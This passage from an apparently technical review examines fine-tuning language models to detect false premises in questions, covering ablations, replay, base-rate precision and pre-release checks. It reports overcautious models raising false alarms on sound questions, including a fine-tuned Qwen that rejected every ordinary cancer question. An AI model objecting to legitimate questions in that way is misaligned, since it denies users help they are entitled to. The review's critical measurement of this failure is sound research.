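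Averaged over the four models, the three-stage method beat plain fine-tuning on HaluEval by 9.5 points for misleading questions and 6.0 for clean ones. On commonsense questions, the leads were about 5 and 4.5 points, respectively. So roughly a third of the HaluEval lead is specific to misleading questions, and very little of the commonsense lead is. Improving answers to all questions is still useful, but these results are weak evidence that the models learned to handle false premises.

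### What each stage contributed

Li and colleagues also tested the two Llama models after each stage. For Llama3-8B, the scores were:

| Training so far | HaluEval-QA-mis | CQA | CQA-mis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49.6% | 70.8% | 64.9% |
| Detection | 62.1% | 73.5% | 67.4% |
| Detection and correction | 63.0% | 74.8% | 68.9% |
| All three stages | 66.9% | 76.4% | 70.0% |
| *Plain fine-tuning instead* | 53.2% | 69.3% | 64.3% |

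Detection training accounted for 12.5 of the 17.3 points gained on HaluEval-QA-mis. Detection training alone beat plain fine-tuning on all three tests. Answering training added another 3.9 points, about as much as the 3.6 points that plain fine-tuning added to the original model's score.

Correction training added only 0.9 points. The standard deviation across the three runs was 1.2 points before this stage and 0.7 after it, so the standard error of the difference is about 0.8. Chance could easily produce a gain that small, although the model also improved slightly on every other test after this stage. The result is consistent with the doubts about the correction loss, which as printed would reward bad rewrites. A trainer short of time could reasonably skip this stage, at least if the aim is a higher score on tests like these. A model that needs to correct users' mistakes still needs correction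 training, probably with a different loss.

Detection training mattered much less for the smaller model, Llama3.2-3B. Its accuracy rose from 46.2% to 48.4% after detection training, 48.7% after correction and 52.5% after answering, so the last stage supplied more than half of the gain. Part of the total gain reflects fewer failed replies, which Li and colleagues define as those containing neither YES nor NO, or both. Failures on this test fell from 5.7% to 2.1%. If failed replies count as wrong, accuracy on usable replies rose from 49.0% to 53.6%, which is still close to guessing.

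### Transfer to other tasks

The models trained only on HaluEval's question-answering set, but their scores also rose on other tasks. The three-stage version of Llama3-8B beat the plain fine-tuned version by 8.9 points at spotting hallucinated summaries (62.7% against 53.8%) and by 9.5 points on dialogue (68.6% against 59.1%). For Qwen2.5-14B, the leads were 2.5 and 0.9 points. Li and colleagues take such results as evidence of strong generalisation across tasks, and point out that plain fine-tuning on the same questions did little for other tasks.

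However, the summary and dialogue tests use the same format as detection training, in which the model reads a text and answers YES if something is wrong with it and NO otherwise. Detection training includes 8,000 examples in this format, half with each answer, while plain fine-tuning includes none. A model could improve on these tests just by answering YES more readily. Suppose it scores hallucinated answers as slightly more likely to be wrong than correct ones, but outputs NO for nearly everything. Its accuracy will be about 50%. If training lowers its threshold for YES, its accuracy will rise even though it is no better at telling the two kinds of answer apart.

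Llama3.2-3B's score on summaries rose from 27.2% to 57.4%, the largest gain in the paper, but the model may only have learned to stop mixing up YES and NO. Its original score was far below guessing, so it must have been getting the labels systematically wrong. If the 13.7% of its replies that were unusable count as wrong, it gave the opposite of the right label in the remaining 59.1% of cases. Swapping every YES and NO would therefore have raised its score to 59.1%, slightly more than all three stages of training achieved.

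The commonsense questions are multiple choice, so the yes/no format can't explain the gains on them in the same way. The three-stage models beat the plain ones by 1.7 to 7.1 points on clean commonsense questions and by 3.8 to 5.7 points on misleading ones. With only 1,221 questions, a score near 70% has a standard error of about 1.3 points from the choice of questions alone, so the smallest leads could be due to chance. But the three-stage models lead in all eight comparisons, so some real improvement is likely.

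It's hard to say what caused it. The models may have become more careful readers, as Li and colleagues suggest. They may also have become better at giving a short answer that a program can score, since the detection prompt forbids extra output. Li and colleagues report unusable replies for the yes/no tests but not for the multiple-choice ones, so there is no way to check.

The last test, TruthfulQA, asks questions that tempt people to repeat common misconceptions. Li and colleagues compared the models' replies with reference answers using three measures. BLEU, like ROUGE, counts shared words and phrases, while BLEURT is a small trained model that rates similarity in meaning. Each cell gives the scores of the original, plain and three-stage versions:

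| Model | BLEURT | BLEU | ROUGE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.613 / 0.617 / 0.632 | 0.517 / 0.523 / 0.534 | 0.527 / 0.521 / 0.556 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.636 / 0.633 / 0.678 | 0.543 / 0.562 / 0.551 | 0.570 / 0.577 / 0.589 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.625 / 0.607 / 0.668 | 0.489 / 0.503 / 0.528 | 0.553 / 0.562 / 0.586 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.709 / 0.721 / 0.748 | 0.582 / 0.577 / 0.615 | 0.609 / 0.613 / 0.642 |

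The three-stage version scored highest in 11 of the 12 comparisons, the exception being BLEU for Qwen2-7B, where plain fine-tuning scored highest. The margins are small, and BLEU and ROUGE measure shared wording, which is a poor guide to truth. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared ROUGE with human judgements of 200 answers to factual questions. ROUGE's agreement with the human labels was 0.142, against 0.723 for a language model acting as judge. The sample was chosen to include many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so the difference would be smaller on typical answers. ROUGE also gave low scores to nearly all answers longer than 100 tokens, whether or not they were true. Training on short answers could therefore raise a model's ROUGE score just by making its replies shorter.

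BLEURT wasn't part of that comparison and may be more reliable. But *TruthfulQA* (2021) had already introduced a better tool, a GPT-3 judge fine-tuned on human ratings. It predicted with 90 to 96% accuracy whether people would rate an answer as true. Li and colleagues don't report a score from it.

### Experiments that would separate the causes

The plain model is a weak baseline because it received less training than the three-stage model, and the training was of a different kind. If the three-stage model made four passes in every stage, it received about 625 weight updates, compared with about 250 for the plain model. The three-stage model also learned which questions were misleading and what their clean versions were.

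Li and colleagues say only that plain fine-tuning used the same two sets of questions. They don't say what the target answers to the misleading questions were, or whether they tuned the learning rate for each method. Plain fine-tuning lowered Llama3-8B's scores on both commonsense tests, possibly because the learning rate was too high.

These runs would help to show where the lead comes from:

| Run | What it would test |
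| --- | --- |
| Plain fine-tuning for 625 updates, with its own learning rate | Whether longer training is enough |
| Detection training with shuffled labels | Whether practice with the YES/NO format is enough |
| Detection training with NO for a misleading question and YES for a clean one | Whether the gain depends on YES meaning "something is wrong" |
| Detection and answering, without correction | Whether the correction stage is needed |
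| All three tasks mixed together in one run | Whether the order of the stages matters |
| Plain fine-tuning on answers that also correct the question | Whether the model needs separate stages or just better answers to learn from |

The shuffled-label run is probably the most informative. The model would see the same questions and give the same two answers equally often, but the labels would no longer be related to the premises. If its scores on summaries and dialogue rose as much as before, that gain would have little to do with misleading questions. The last run in the table matters most to anyone building a chatbot because it is the simplest alternative to the three-stage method.

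### A later comparison that counts corrections

Nobody seems to have published a replication of the three-stage method. The closest thing is Wang and colleagues' test of DEDUCE, which trains a model to diagnose a question's errors before it plans and writes a reply. They left out the three-stage method but compared DEDUCE with plain LoRA fine-tuning, using the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes for both.

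Their measurements are also closer to what users need. A language model, o3-mini, graded each reply on DEDUCE's five-point scale, and a score of 4 or 5 counted as a correction. In a check on 100 replies, its grades correlated strongly with those of two human raters (*r* = 0.92). One test used false-premise questions from FalseQA. The other, MisFactQA, includes questions with contradictions or several errors as well as simple false premises, such as why David Trimble won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1999. (He won it in 1998.) The models corrected these shares of the faulty questions:

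| Model | FalseQA: original | Plain | DEDUCE | MisFactQA: original | Plain | DEDUCE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.1% | 74.6% | 78.6% | 43.5% | 65.2% | 75.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.7% | 52.1% | 76.3% | 36.2% | 74.3% | 81.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 34.8% | 57.1% | 77.7% | 26.2% | 53.9% | 67.2% |

Plain fine-tuning did much better here than in Li and colleagues' tests. It raised Qwen's correction rate on FalseQA by more than 20 points, and DEDUCE added only 4 more. With 687 test questions and a single training run, a 4-point difference could be due to chance. DEDUCE's leads of 21 points for Gemma and 24 for Llama are far too large to be. Llama's gains from plain fine-tuning were uneven, at 9 points on FalseQA and 38 on MisFactQA.

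The comparison isn't entirely fair, even with equal settings. The replies in DEDUCE's training set had all scored 5 on the scale that the test uses. Wang and colleagues don't describe the plain model's target answers. If these came straight from the datasets, DEDUCE had the advantage of training on replies chosen to suit the grader. A third model, trained on the selected replies but without the diagnosis round, would show how much of the lead comes from better examples and how much from that round.

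### Training on questions about images

For *Judge Before Answer*, Li, Fang and colleagues had language models extract a fact from a photograph, such as the number of objects or what a sign means, and write one question that assumes the fact and another that assumes a false version of it. After supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on such questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B compared with its untrained version as follows:

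| Measure | Untrained | Trained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions judged correctly | 75.9% | 79.5% |
| Flagged questions that had a false premise (precision) | 84.0% | 86.2% |
| Accepted questions that were sound | 70.9% | 74.9% |

Recall isn't among the published figures, but these three determine it. Let *a* be the share of questions that the untrained model flagged. Its correct judgements consist of 84.0% of the flagged questions and 70.9% of the rest, so

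$$0.759 = 0.840a + 0.709(1-a)$$

which gives *a* ≈ 0.38. The model correctly flagged about 32% of all questions, wrongly flagged 6% and missed false premises in another 18%. That makes half of the questions false-premise ones, and the model caught about 64% of them. The same calculation for the trained model gives a recall of about 70%, while false alarms on sound questions fell slightly, from about 12% to 11%. The training therefore did more than make the model object more often.

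The gain in correct judgements was largest for premises about relations, emotions and scenes (71.2% to 75.5%), where the untrained model was weakest. For premises that require logic or common sense, the gain was only 2.5 points (84.3% to 86.8%). In this second group, 89.2% of the trained model's flags were correct, compared with 93.0% for InternVL3-8B, a model without this training.

The baseline is an untrained model, so these results don't show whether the method beats plain fine-tuning, or how much each of the two rounds of training contributed. Reinforcement learning started from a model that had completed only the supervised round, so Li, Fang and colleagues could have tested that model on the same questions to measure how much reinforcement learning added.

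## False alarms on ordinary questions

A model trained to object to false premises may also object to questions that have nothing wrong with them. Hu and colleagues measured this by testing their fine-tuned models on ARC-DA, a collection of ordinary science questions. Before fine-tuning, MACAW-11B challenged 8.7% of the false-premise questions in FalseQA and none of the science questions. After fine-tuning on all 1,187 pairs, it challenged 88.8% of the false-premise questions, but also 12.6% of the science questions.

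Hu and colleagues also scored the model's answers to the science questions by F1, which here measures how closely the words of an answer match those of a reference answer. The average fell from 55.0 to 32.3. False alarms explain less than a third of this drop. If every flagged question had scored zero and the rest had stayed at 55.0, the average would have been about 48. The remaining loss must come from questions that the model did not flag. The model may have become worse at science, or it may have started wording its answers like those in FalseQA, which can lower the score even when an answer is right.

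### Replay

To prevent false alarms, Hu and colleagues used replay, which means mixing ordinary questions into the training data so that the model keeps answering them normally. They paired each batch of FalseQA questions with a batch of science questions from ARC-DA. For MACAW-11B, they reused the same four science questions for 30 batches at a time, so they needed only 80 different ones. Over three passes through the data, the model would have seen each one up to 90 times.

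| Model and training | Recall | False alarms on clean partners | False alarms on science questions | F1 on science questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MACAW-11B, original | 8.7% | 1% | 0.0% | 55.0 |
| MACAW-11B, pairs only | 88.8% | 15% | 12.6% | 32.3 |
| MACAW-11B, pairs and replay | 85.6% | 12% | 1.4% | 49.1 |
| OPT-2.7B, original | 5.0% | 4% | 0.1% | 39.0 |
| OPT-2.7B, pairs only | 75.9% | 25% | 33.2% | 20.8 |
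| OPT-2.7B, pairs and replay | 76.8% | 27% | 3.5% | 35.3 |

The paper doesn't give the rates for clean partners, but they follow from recall *r* and precision *P*. The test has equal numbers of misleading and clean questions, so precision is *r*/(*r* + *f*), where *f* is the false-alarm rate. With replay, MACAW-11B's precision was 87.5%, which gives

$$f=r\left(\frac{1}{P}-1\right)=0.856\left(\frac{1}{0.875}-1\right)\approx 0.122$$

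Replay therefore nearly eliminated false alarms on science questions but had little effect on clean partners. For OPT-2.7B, the false-alarm rate fell by almost 30 points on science questions but rose slightly on clean partners.

The most likely reason is that the replayed questions and the science test came from the same collection. A model can learn to answer anything worded like a science exam normally, without getting better at judging premises. Clean partners don't allow this shortcut, because each one is nearly a copy of a misleading question, with the same topic and often the same odd wording.

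Some of the false alarms on clean questions may also be labelling errors. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, a 2026 paper that reused 1,374 FalseQA questions, reports that "How to light and put out the fire at the same time?" appears under both labels. One duplicate can't account for a false-alarm rate of 12.2%, or about 84 of the 687 clean questions in the test, but a search for exact duplicates would find only the most obvious errors.

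The few false alarms on science questions that remained after replay look like real mistakes. MACAW-11B flagged six questions in all three training runs, and Hu and colleagues are too generous in suggesting that a person might reasonably reject these too. One question asks how sprouting plants exhibit positive gravitropism, which they do when their roots grow downwards. The model answered that plants are not animals and can't do this. Another asks why carnivores depend on plants (their prey eat plants), and the model answered that carnivores don't depend on them. Both answers resemble FalseQA's explanations, which often take the form "X is not Y".

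Replay can also lower recall when there are few pairs. With 256 pairs and 20 replayed questions, MACAW-11B's recall fell from 81.3% to 72.1%. The runs varied widely, with standard deviations of 4.6 and 7.0 points, so the true drop could be smaller.

### How many flags would be right in practice

Half of the questions in FalseQA's test are misleading. The base rate, the share of misleading questions among all those a system receives, is usually much lower. Wang and colleagues estimate it at about 13% for chatbot conversations. If *b* is the base rate, precision becomes

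$$P=\frac{br}{br+(1-b)f}$$

Suppose 1,000 users each ask a question and 130 of the questions are misleading. With a recall of 85.6%, the model correctly flags 111 of them. If it flags 12.2% of the other 870, it adds 106 wrong flags, and only about half of its flags are correct. At a false-alarm rate of 1.4%, it adds 12 wrong flags, and about 90% of its flags are correct. The table repeats the calculation for 8% and 21%, the ends of the plausible range for the 12.2% estimate, which comes from a small sample.

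| Base rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags at 12.2% | Precision | Wrong flags at 1.4% | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8% | 68 | 112 | 38% | 13 | 84% |
| 13% | 111 | 106 | 51% | 12 | 90% |
| 21% | 180 | 96 | 65% | 11 | 94% |

A chatbot's false-alarm rate would probably fall between the 1.4% measured on questions from the replay collection and the 12.2% measured on near copies of absurd questions, since most users ask neither kind.

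Compared with the original MACAW-11B, the version with replay would correct about 100 more users per 1,000. It would also wrongly challenge about 100 more users at the higher rate, or about 12 more at the lower rate. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the subject. Unnecessary objections may be worth accepting on questions about drug doses, where missing a false premise could be dangerous, but on questions about films they are a nuisance.

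A lower base rate also requires a higher threshold. A model trained on equal numbers of misleading and clean questions learns probabilities that fit an even split. If those probabilities are accurate, moving to a base rate of 13% multiplies the odds that a question is misleading by 0.13/0.87, or about 0.15. The model should then flag a question only when its unadjusted probability is above 0.87, instead of 0.5. Raising the threshold requires no retraining, but it lowers recall, and a trainer should check it on real questions because fine-tuned models are often overconfident.

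### The trade-off across methods

In August 2026, Wang and colleagues published the broadest comparison of gains on false-premise questions with losses on ordinary ones. They tested four open models of around 8 billion parameters and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Besides asking the questions directly, they tried special prompts, fact-checking, switching off attention heads and, for one model, fine-tuning. The test questions came from four collections:

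| Collection | Source | False-premise questions | Ordinary questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CREPE | Reddit | 751 | 2,253 |
| (QA)² | Search engine queries | 283 | 283 |
| Syn-QA² | Wikidata facts | 300 | 300 |
| Cancer-Myth | Language models, checked by physicians | 100 | 100 |

Gemini 3 Flash scored every answer from 1 to 5, using a separate scale for each type of question:

| Score | Answer to a false-premise question | Answer to an ordinary question |
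| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Accepts or ignores the false claim | Says or implies that the question has a false premise |
| 2 | Doesn't clearly reject the claim, or corrects it wrongly | Consists mostly of needless doubt |
| 3 | Questions the claim or tells the user to check it | Neither rejects the question nor answers it directly |
| 4 | Rejects the claim, with minor errors in the explanation | Answers, with minor needless caveats |
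| 5 | Rejects the claim and explains why it is false | Answers without needless doubt |

Three graduate students scored a sample of answers to check Gemini's grading. On 86 to 93% of them, Gemini's score was at least as close to the average of two students' scores as the third student's score was. This check left out Cancer-Myth, which needs medical expertise.

In almost every setting, methods that did better on false-premise questions did worse on ordinary ones. Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern on Cancer-Myth, where an optimised prompt raised accuracy on false-premise questions to 80% but also made the model object to 41% of sound questions. If 13% of all questions had false premises, fewer than a quarter of the model's objections would be justified.

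The size of the loss on ordinary questions varies. On CREPE, with four retrieved passages, Gemini gave good corrections (a score of 4 or 5) to 52% of false-premise questions when it answered directly and 74% when it checked the premises first. Its share of good replies to ordinary questions fell only from 99% to 96%.

To estimate performance in real use, Wang and colleagues weighted the two average scores by the base rate:

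$$V = 0.13\,V_F+0.87\,V_T$$

Here *V*_F is the average score on false-premise questions and *V*_T is the average score on ordinary ones. Simply asking the model to answer was the best method by this measure.

The weighting makes that result hard to avoid. Models that answered directly often scored close to 5 on ordinary questions, so other methods had little room to improve there. A method that gains a full point on false-premise questions falls behind if it loses more than 0.15 points on ordinary ones. The formula also counts missing a cancer myth and objecting unnecessarily as equally serious.

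The scale for ordinary questions measures only how an answer treats the question's premises, not whether the answer is right. The grader is instructed to ignore helpfulness, so a model that confidently names Venus as the fourth planet from the Sun could score 5. The study shows how often each method causes needless doubt, but it can't detect the kind of damage that Hu and colleagues found in MACAW-11B's science answers.

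### How firm is the 13%?

The estimate comes from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Wang and colleagues drew 500 random messages that ended in a question mark, and one of the researchers worked through them until 100 usable questions were labelled. Other annotators then labelled the same 100 questions and agreed with the first on 85.

That leaves 15 disagreements, more than the about 13 questions in the false-premise group, so a different annotator could change the result considerably, even on the same questions. The sample also excludes questions that the annotator couldn't judge without expert knowledge, and requests that don't end in a question mark, such as "Write an article on why vaccines cause autism."

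Wang and colleagues point out that the rate may be higher in fields such as medicine and law, where users often lack the relevant knowledge. Xiong and colleagues found incorrect assumptions in a considerable portion of the medical questions they collected. A company that runs a medical chatbot should label a few hundred of its own users' questions instead of relying on the 13% figure.

### One fine-tuning recipe, two opposite failures

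Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA, following Hu and colleagues' recipe, once for Cancer-Myth and once for CREPE. Without any documents to consult, the model scored as follows:

| Measure | Cancer-Myth: original | Fine-tuned | CREPE: original | Fine-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False-premise questions with a score of 4 or 5 | 1% | 89% | 24% | 19% |
| Ordinary questions with a score of 4 or 5 | 100% | 0% | 98% | 93% |
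| Weighted score | 4.49 | 1.43 | 4.54 | 4.38 |

The scores for false-premise questions alone would make the Cancer-Myth training look like a great success. But the model also rejected all 100 ordinary questions, each with the lowest possible score. The weighted score makes the damage clear. On false-premise questions, 6% of the fine-tuned model's answers scored 1, 5% scored 2, 27% scored 4 and 62% scored 5, an average of 4.34. Its average on ordinary questions was 1, so

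$$V=0.13\times 4.34+0.87\times 1\approx 1.43$$

compared with 4.49 before training.

One of the sound questions in Cancer-Myth comes from a man whose pregnant wife has breast cancer. Her oncologist has strongly recommended ending the pregnancy, and the couple want to find an agency that matches cancer survivors with surrogates. A model that rejects every ordinary question would wrongly tell the couple they have misunderstood something.

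This failure comes from the training data. Cancer-Myth has no reference answers for its ordinary questions, so Wang and colleagues took the ordinary training questions from ARC-DA. As a result, every cancer question in training had a false premise, and every ordinary question came from a science exam. The model could reach a low loss by objecting to any question about cancer, without checking whether its premise was true.

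Another result fits this explanation. When the fine-tuned model received all the available documents, only 8% of its answers to false-premise questions scored 4 or 5, and 82% scored 1, but it still rejected every ordinary question. It had probably learned to object regardless of the question, and the long documents made it object to the wrong thing.

A test on held-out ARC-DA questions might have missed the problem entirely, because the model had learned to answer those normally. The 1.4% that Hu and colleagues report for MACAW-11B comes from that kind of test. Their model also trained on clean partners, so it could not rely on such a simple rule, but their result for science questions is still weak evidence about ordinary questions on other subjects. Replaying questions from an unrelated collection does not replace training on clean questions about the same subject.

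CREPE has ordinary questions on the same subjects, and training made the model slightly worse on both measures there. Good corrections fell from 24% to 19%, and good replies to ordinary questions fell from 98% to 93%. With four passages or all of them, good corrections fell by 6 to 8 points, so the decline is probably not due to chance, although each condition seems to have had only one training run.

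Two features of CREPE probably contributed. Its training set has 905 false-premise questions and 2,533 ordinary ones, so a model that can't tell them apart does best by treating them all as ordinary. The two kinds are also hard for Qwen2.5-7B to tell apart, as Wagner's tests on questions from the same Reddit forum showed.

### Training that reduced false alarms

A model can get better at detection without raising more false alarms. In *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists*, Yin (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B to judge whether evidence supports a causal claim. This task differs from correcting a question but carries the same risk of objecting too often. Yin tested the model with prompts telling it to act on an analysis, without inviting it to evaluate the analysis first.

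| Training | Flawed claims correctly refused | Sound claims wrongly refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 25% | 8.9% |
| Claims with the right answers | 100% | 1.1% |
| Claims with scrambled answers | 5% | 91.1% |

Training on the right answers made the model better at both. Training it the same way on answers that belonged to other claims made it refuse nearly everything, but it rarely gave the right reason. This suggests that false alarms depend heavily on whether each training answer fits its question, and less on how many of those answers are refusals.

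The 1.1% false-alarm rate calls for some caution. Only 5 of the 281 sound claims came from outside the kind of data used in training, and the rate comes from an automatic grader, which Yin considers unreliable on this material. In two further grading sessions, also done by language models, the graders rechecked 18 of the trained model's replies and found at most one wrong refusal. There were only 40 flawed claims, so the true rate of correct refusal could be as low as 91%.

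### Flags on standard datasets

False alarms can also look like discoveries. After training Qwen2-7B to detect misleading questions, Li and colleagues ran it on several standard datasets and found that it flagged 3.9 to 14.6% of the questions. They interpret these as questions that contain misleading information. They then removed the flagged questions and tested the original Qwen2-7B again:

| Dataset | Flagged | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy without flagged questions |
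| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HaluEval, summaries | 3.9% | 51.5% | 53.6% |
| HaluEval, dialogue | 14.6% | 70.3% | 71.1% |
| HaluEval, questions | 13.5% | 54.5% | 57.2% |
| CQA | 10.4% | 70.4% | 73.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 6.3% | Not tested | Not tested |

The rise in accuracy means that the flagged questions were harder for the original model. Accuracy on all questions is the average of the accuracies on flagged and unflagged questions, weighted by the share of questions in each group. This implies an accuracy of about 37% on HaluEval's flagged questions, compared with 57.2% on the others, and about 47% on CQA's flagged questions, compared with 73.1% on the others.

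Li and colleagues take this as evidence that false information in the questions misled the model. But a question with true premises can still be hard because it is long, obscure or badly written. A detector that handles such questions poorly may well flag them, and the original model will often answer them incorrectly. The test therefore can't distinguish questions with false premises from difficult ones.

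This result is a problem for the method whether or not the detector's flags are correct. The detector trained on 4,000 original HaluEval questions labelled clean. If the flags are correct, and flawed questions are equally common in the training portion, about 540 of those labels are wrong. If the flags are wrong, the detector has a high false-alarm rate on the same type of question it trained on. Probably some flags are correct and others are not. If half of the flagged HaluEval questions were sound, for example, the false-alarm rate would be about 7%.

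The detector flagged a smaller share of questions in TruthfulQA than in CQA, a test of everyday common sense. This is another reason for doubt, because TruthfulQA targets common misconceptions and one might expect it to contain more misleading questions.

Someone could settle this in a day or two by reading a mix of 100 flagged and 100 unflagged questions without knowing which were flagged. Li and colleagues don't report such a check.

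### Checks before release

A trainer can catch most of these problems by testing the original and fine-tuned models on the same questions. *RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) is useful for such a test. It gave 11 models 4,623 requests for recommendations, each with a faulty premise, along with information about the user and the available items. In one, the user wants a book with a font larger than 12 points, but the information doesn't include font sizes. As a control, it also tested 400 faulty requests alongside clean versions. The models wrongly flagged only 24 of 4,400 clean requests, about 0.5%, but missed around half of the faulty ones. Reporting both rates shows that these models object too rarely.

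For a fine-tuned model, the following checks seem worthwhile:

1. **Test several sources of sound questions.** These should include clean partners, real users' questions on the subjects covered in training, and questions on other subjects. Questions from the replay collection don't count as a test of new material.
2. **Include sound questions that look suspicious.** The Cancer-Myth questions that Zhu and colleagues' physicians judged sound are a good model.
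3. **Grade the answers as well as the flags.** A model can stop raising false alarms and still answer less accurately than before.
4. **Read every flag on a sound question.** Some will turn out to be labelling errors, and the rest will show what the model is reacting to.
5. **Train at least three times.** Without replay, MACAW-11B's false-alarm rate on science questions had a standard deviation of 6.6 points across runs, so one good run could be luck.
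6. **Test with and without documents** if the finished system will use a search engine.
7. **Calculate precision at a realistic base rate,** using a sample of the system's own traffic where possible.

The last check also gives a target. To reach precision *P* with recall *r* and base rate *b*, the false-alarm rate can be at most

$$f_{\max}=\frac{br(1-P)}{(1-b)P}$$

If the model's recall is 85.6%, a precision of 90% requires a false-alarm rate of at most 1.4% when 13% of questions are misleading, and at most 0.8% when 8% are.

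Small tests can't confirm rates this low. Yin uses the Wilson interval, a standard way of putting a range around a percentage, and reports that 3 wrong refusals in 281 are compatible with a true rate of up to 3.1%. If a test of *n* questions produces no false alarms at all, the upper end of the 95% interval is

$$\frac{3.84}{n+3.84}$$

A model that raises no false alarms on 100 questions could still plausibly have a rate as high as 3.7%. Showing that the rate is probably below 1.4% requires no false alarms on about 270 questions, or at most 6 on 1,000. The questions should be a random sample, since a few hundred variations on one topic are weak evidence about other topics.

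If the model fails, the pattern of false alarms suggests what to change:

| Result | Likely cause | First thing to try |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False alarms mainly on clean partners | The model reacts to wording that both questions share, or some labels are wrong | Check the labels, then add pairs with smaller differences |
| False alarms on nearly every question about one subject | The subject gives away the label | Add clean questions about that subject |
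| False alarms mainly on obscure facts | The model rejects what it doesn't recognise | Remove pairs whose facts the model doesn't know |
| Few false alarms but worse answers | The model has forgotten something or changed its style of answering | Add replay from several sources, or train for fewer passes |
| Slightly too many false alarms everywhere | The threshold suits the training mix instead of real traffic | Raise the threshold and measure recall again |

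## Transfer to new subjects and to questions people really ask

A model trained on a thousand pairs in which someone has swapped a name or a date might learn to check whatever a question takes for granted, or it might learn to check only names and dates and accept a question that assumes the wrong cause. Testing it on a random sample of the same pairs wouldn't show which it had learned. Li and colleagues' gains on summaries and dialogue don't show this either, because those tests share the yes/no format of detection training.

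New questions can differ from the training pairs in at least five ways. If the training set includes "When did Zuckerberg start Google?", the differences might look like this:

| What changes | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Subject | When did Mozart write the *Eroica* Symphony? (Beethoven wrote it.) |
| Subtlety | When did Larry Page and Sergey Brin start Google at MIT? (They were at Stanford.) |
| Number of steps | When did the founder of Facebook start the company that makes Chrome? |
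| Wording | doing a project on zuckerberg, what year did he get google going? |
| Insistence | Everyone knows that Zuckerberg started Google. Write an article about how he did it. |

Real users' questions often combine several of these.

### What edited pairs leave out

Researchers have tried minimal pairs on other language tasks, calling them counterfactually augmented data. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to turn negative film reviews into positive ones, and vice versa, without unnecessary changes. A small network trained on the original reviews correctly classified 79.3% of original test reviews but only 55.7% of edited ones, where guessing scores 50%. After training on both original and edited reviews, it scored 81.7% on the original test reviews and 92.0% on the edited ones.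 However, the edited test reviews came from the same editing exercise as the training reviews, so the 92.0% is weak evidence of how well the network would classify text from other sources.

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested whether training on edited examples helps a model handle text from new sources. Their task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained one model on 1,700 original examples plus edited versions of them, 8,300 in total, and another on 8,300 ordinary examples. The first model did no better than the second on text from new sources, though it did beat a model trained on the 1,700 originals alone. The edited set was also less varied, with 42,500 different four-word sequences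 compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, trace the problem to the same property that makes pairs attractive. A model trained on pairs learns to ignore whatever both halves share. This helps if the shared feature is a shortcut, such as the topic, but the feature may also be good evidence that nobody edited. In their example, a lady's two children are eating pizza, and an editor makes a true statement about them false by changing "eating" to "drinking". A model trained on many such edits learns to look at verbs, and may then accept a statement that she has three children. For a simple linear model, Joshi and He prove that editing too little of the useful evidence can give worse results than not editing at all.

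If the error in every misleading training question is a swapped name, every causal claim in the set is true. Checking causal claims then never lowers the loss, so training doesn't teach the model to check them.

Joshi and He tested this by sorting edits into types and training on one type at a time. Each model saw 1,400 examples of natural language inference. The columns give accuracy on test examples with four types of edit:

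| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Number changed | Negation changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary examples | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
| Pairs with a word replaced | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Pairs with words inserted | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |
| Pairs with a phrase replaced | 77.1% | 76.4% | 71.3% | 66.8% |

Training on inserted words gave the best score on inserted words and the worst on everything else. Training on replaced phrases transferred much better, probably because that category includes many kinds of change. When Joshi and He added more types of edit while keeping the number of examples fixed, accuracy on text from new sources rose.

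A second experiment, on yes-or-no questions about a passage, was more encouraging. Only 683 of the 9,427 training examples were edited. Training on examples with single words replaced raised accuracy on questions with changed numbers from 61.0% to 70.8%, and on questions with inserted words from 57.1% to 66.8%. So training on one type of edit doesn't always lower accuracy on others. But on a different collection of reading questions, adding more edited data lowered the score.

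Training on pairs can also teach a model shortcuts. Crowd workers often made a statement false by adding a word such as "not", which strengthened an existing link between negation and contradiction. On sentences designed to break that link, accuracy was 49.6% after training on pairs and 57.5% after training on ordinary examples. An annotator who makes questions misleading by adding "never" or "first" could cause the same problem.

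One remedy is to allow larger edits. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to write looser, more natural rewrites of film reviews, and in some settings these worked better as training data than minimal edits made by people. With misleading questions, however, larger differences within a pair offer more clues besides the false premise, so it seems safer to use several kinds of small edit than one kind of large edit.

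All of these experiments used models far smaller than today's, and it isn't clear how model size affects the results. A large model has learned to use many more kinds of evidence before fine-tuning starts, so a narrow set of pairs may do it less harm, though it may also have less to gain. In Joshi and He's comparison of two pretrained models, the weaker one scored about the same with pairs as with ordinary data (60.2% against 59.7%), while the stronger one scored lower with pairs (70.0% against 73.8%).

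### False premises from real users

The first detectors trained on natural false premises did only moderately well. Yu and colleagues trained theirs on 3,462 Reddit questions from CREPE and tested them on 3,004 questions that users posted later. They scored the results by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for false-premise questions and ordinary questions. Since 75% of the test questions are ordinary, a program that labels every question ordinary gets an F1 of 85.7 for ordinary questions and 0 for false-premise questions, for a macro-F1 of 42.9.

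| Detector | Macro-F1 |
| --- | --- |
| Calls every question ordinary | 42.9 |
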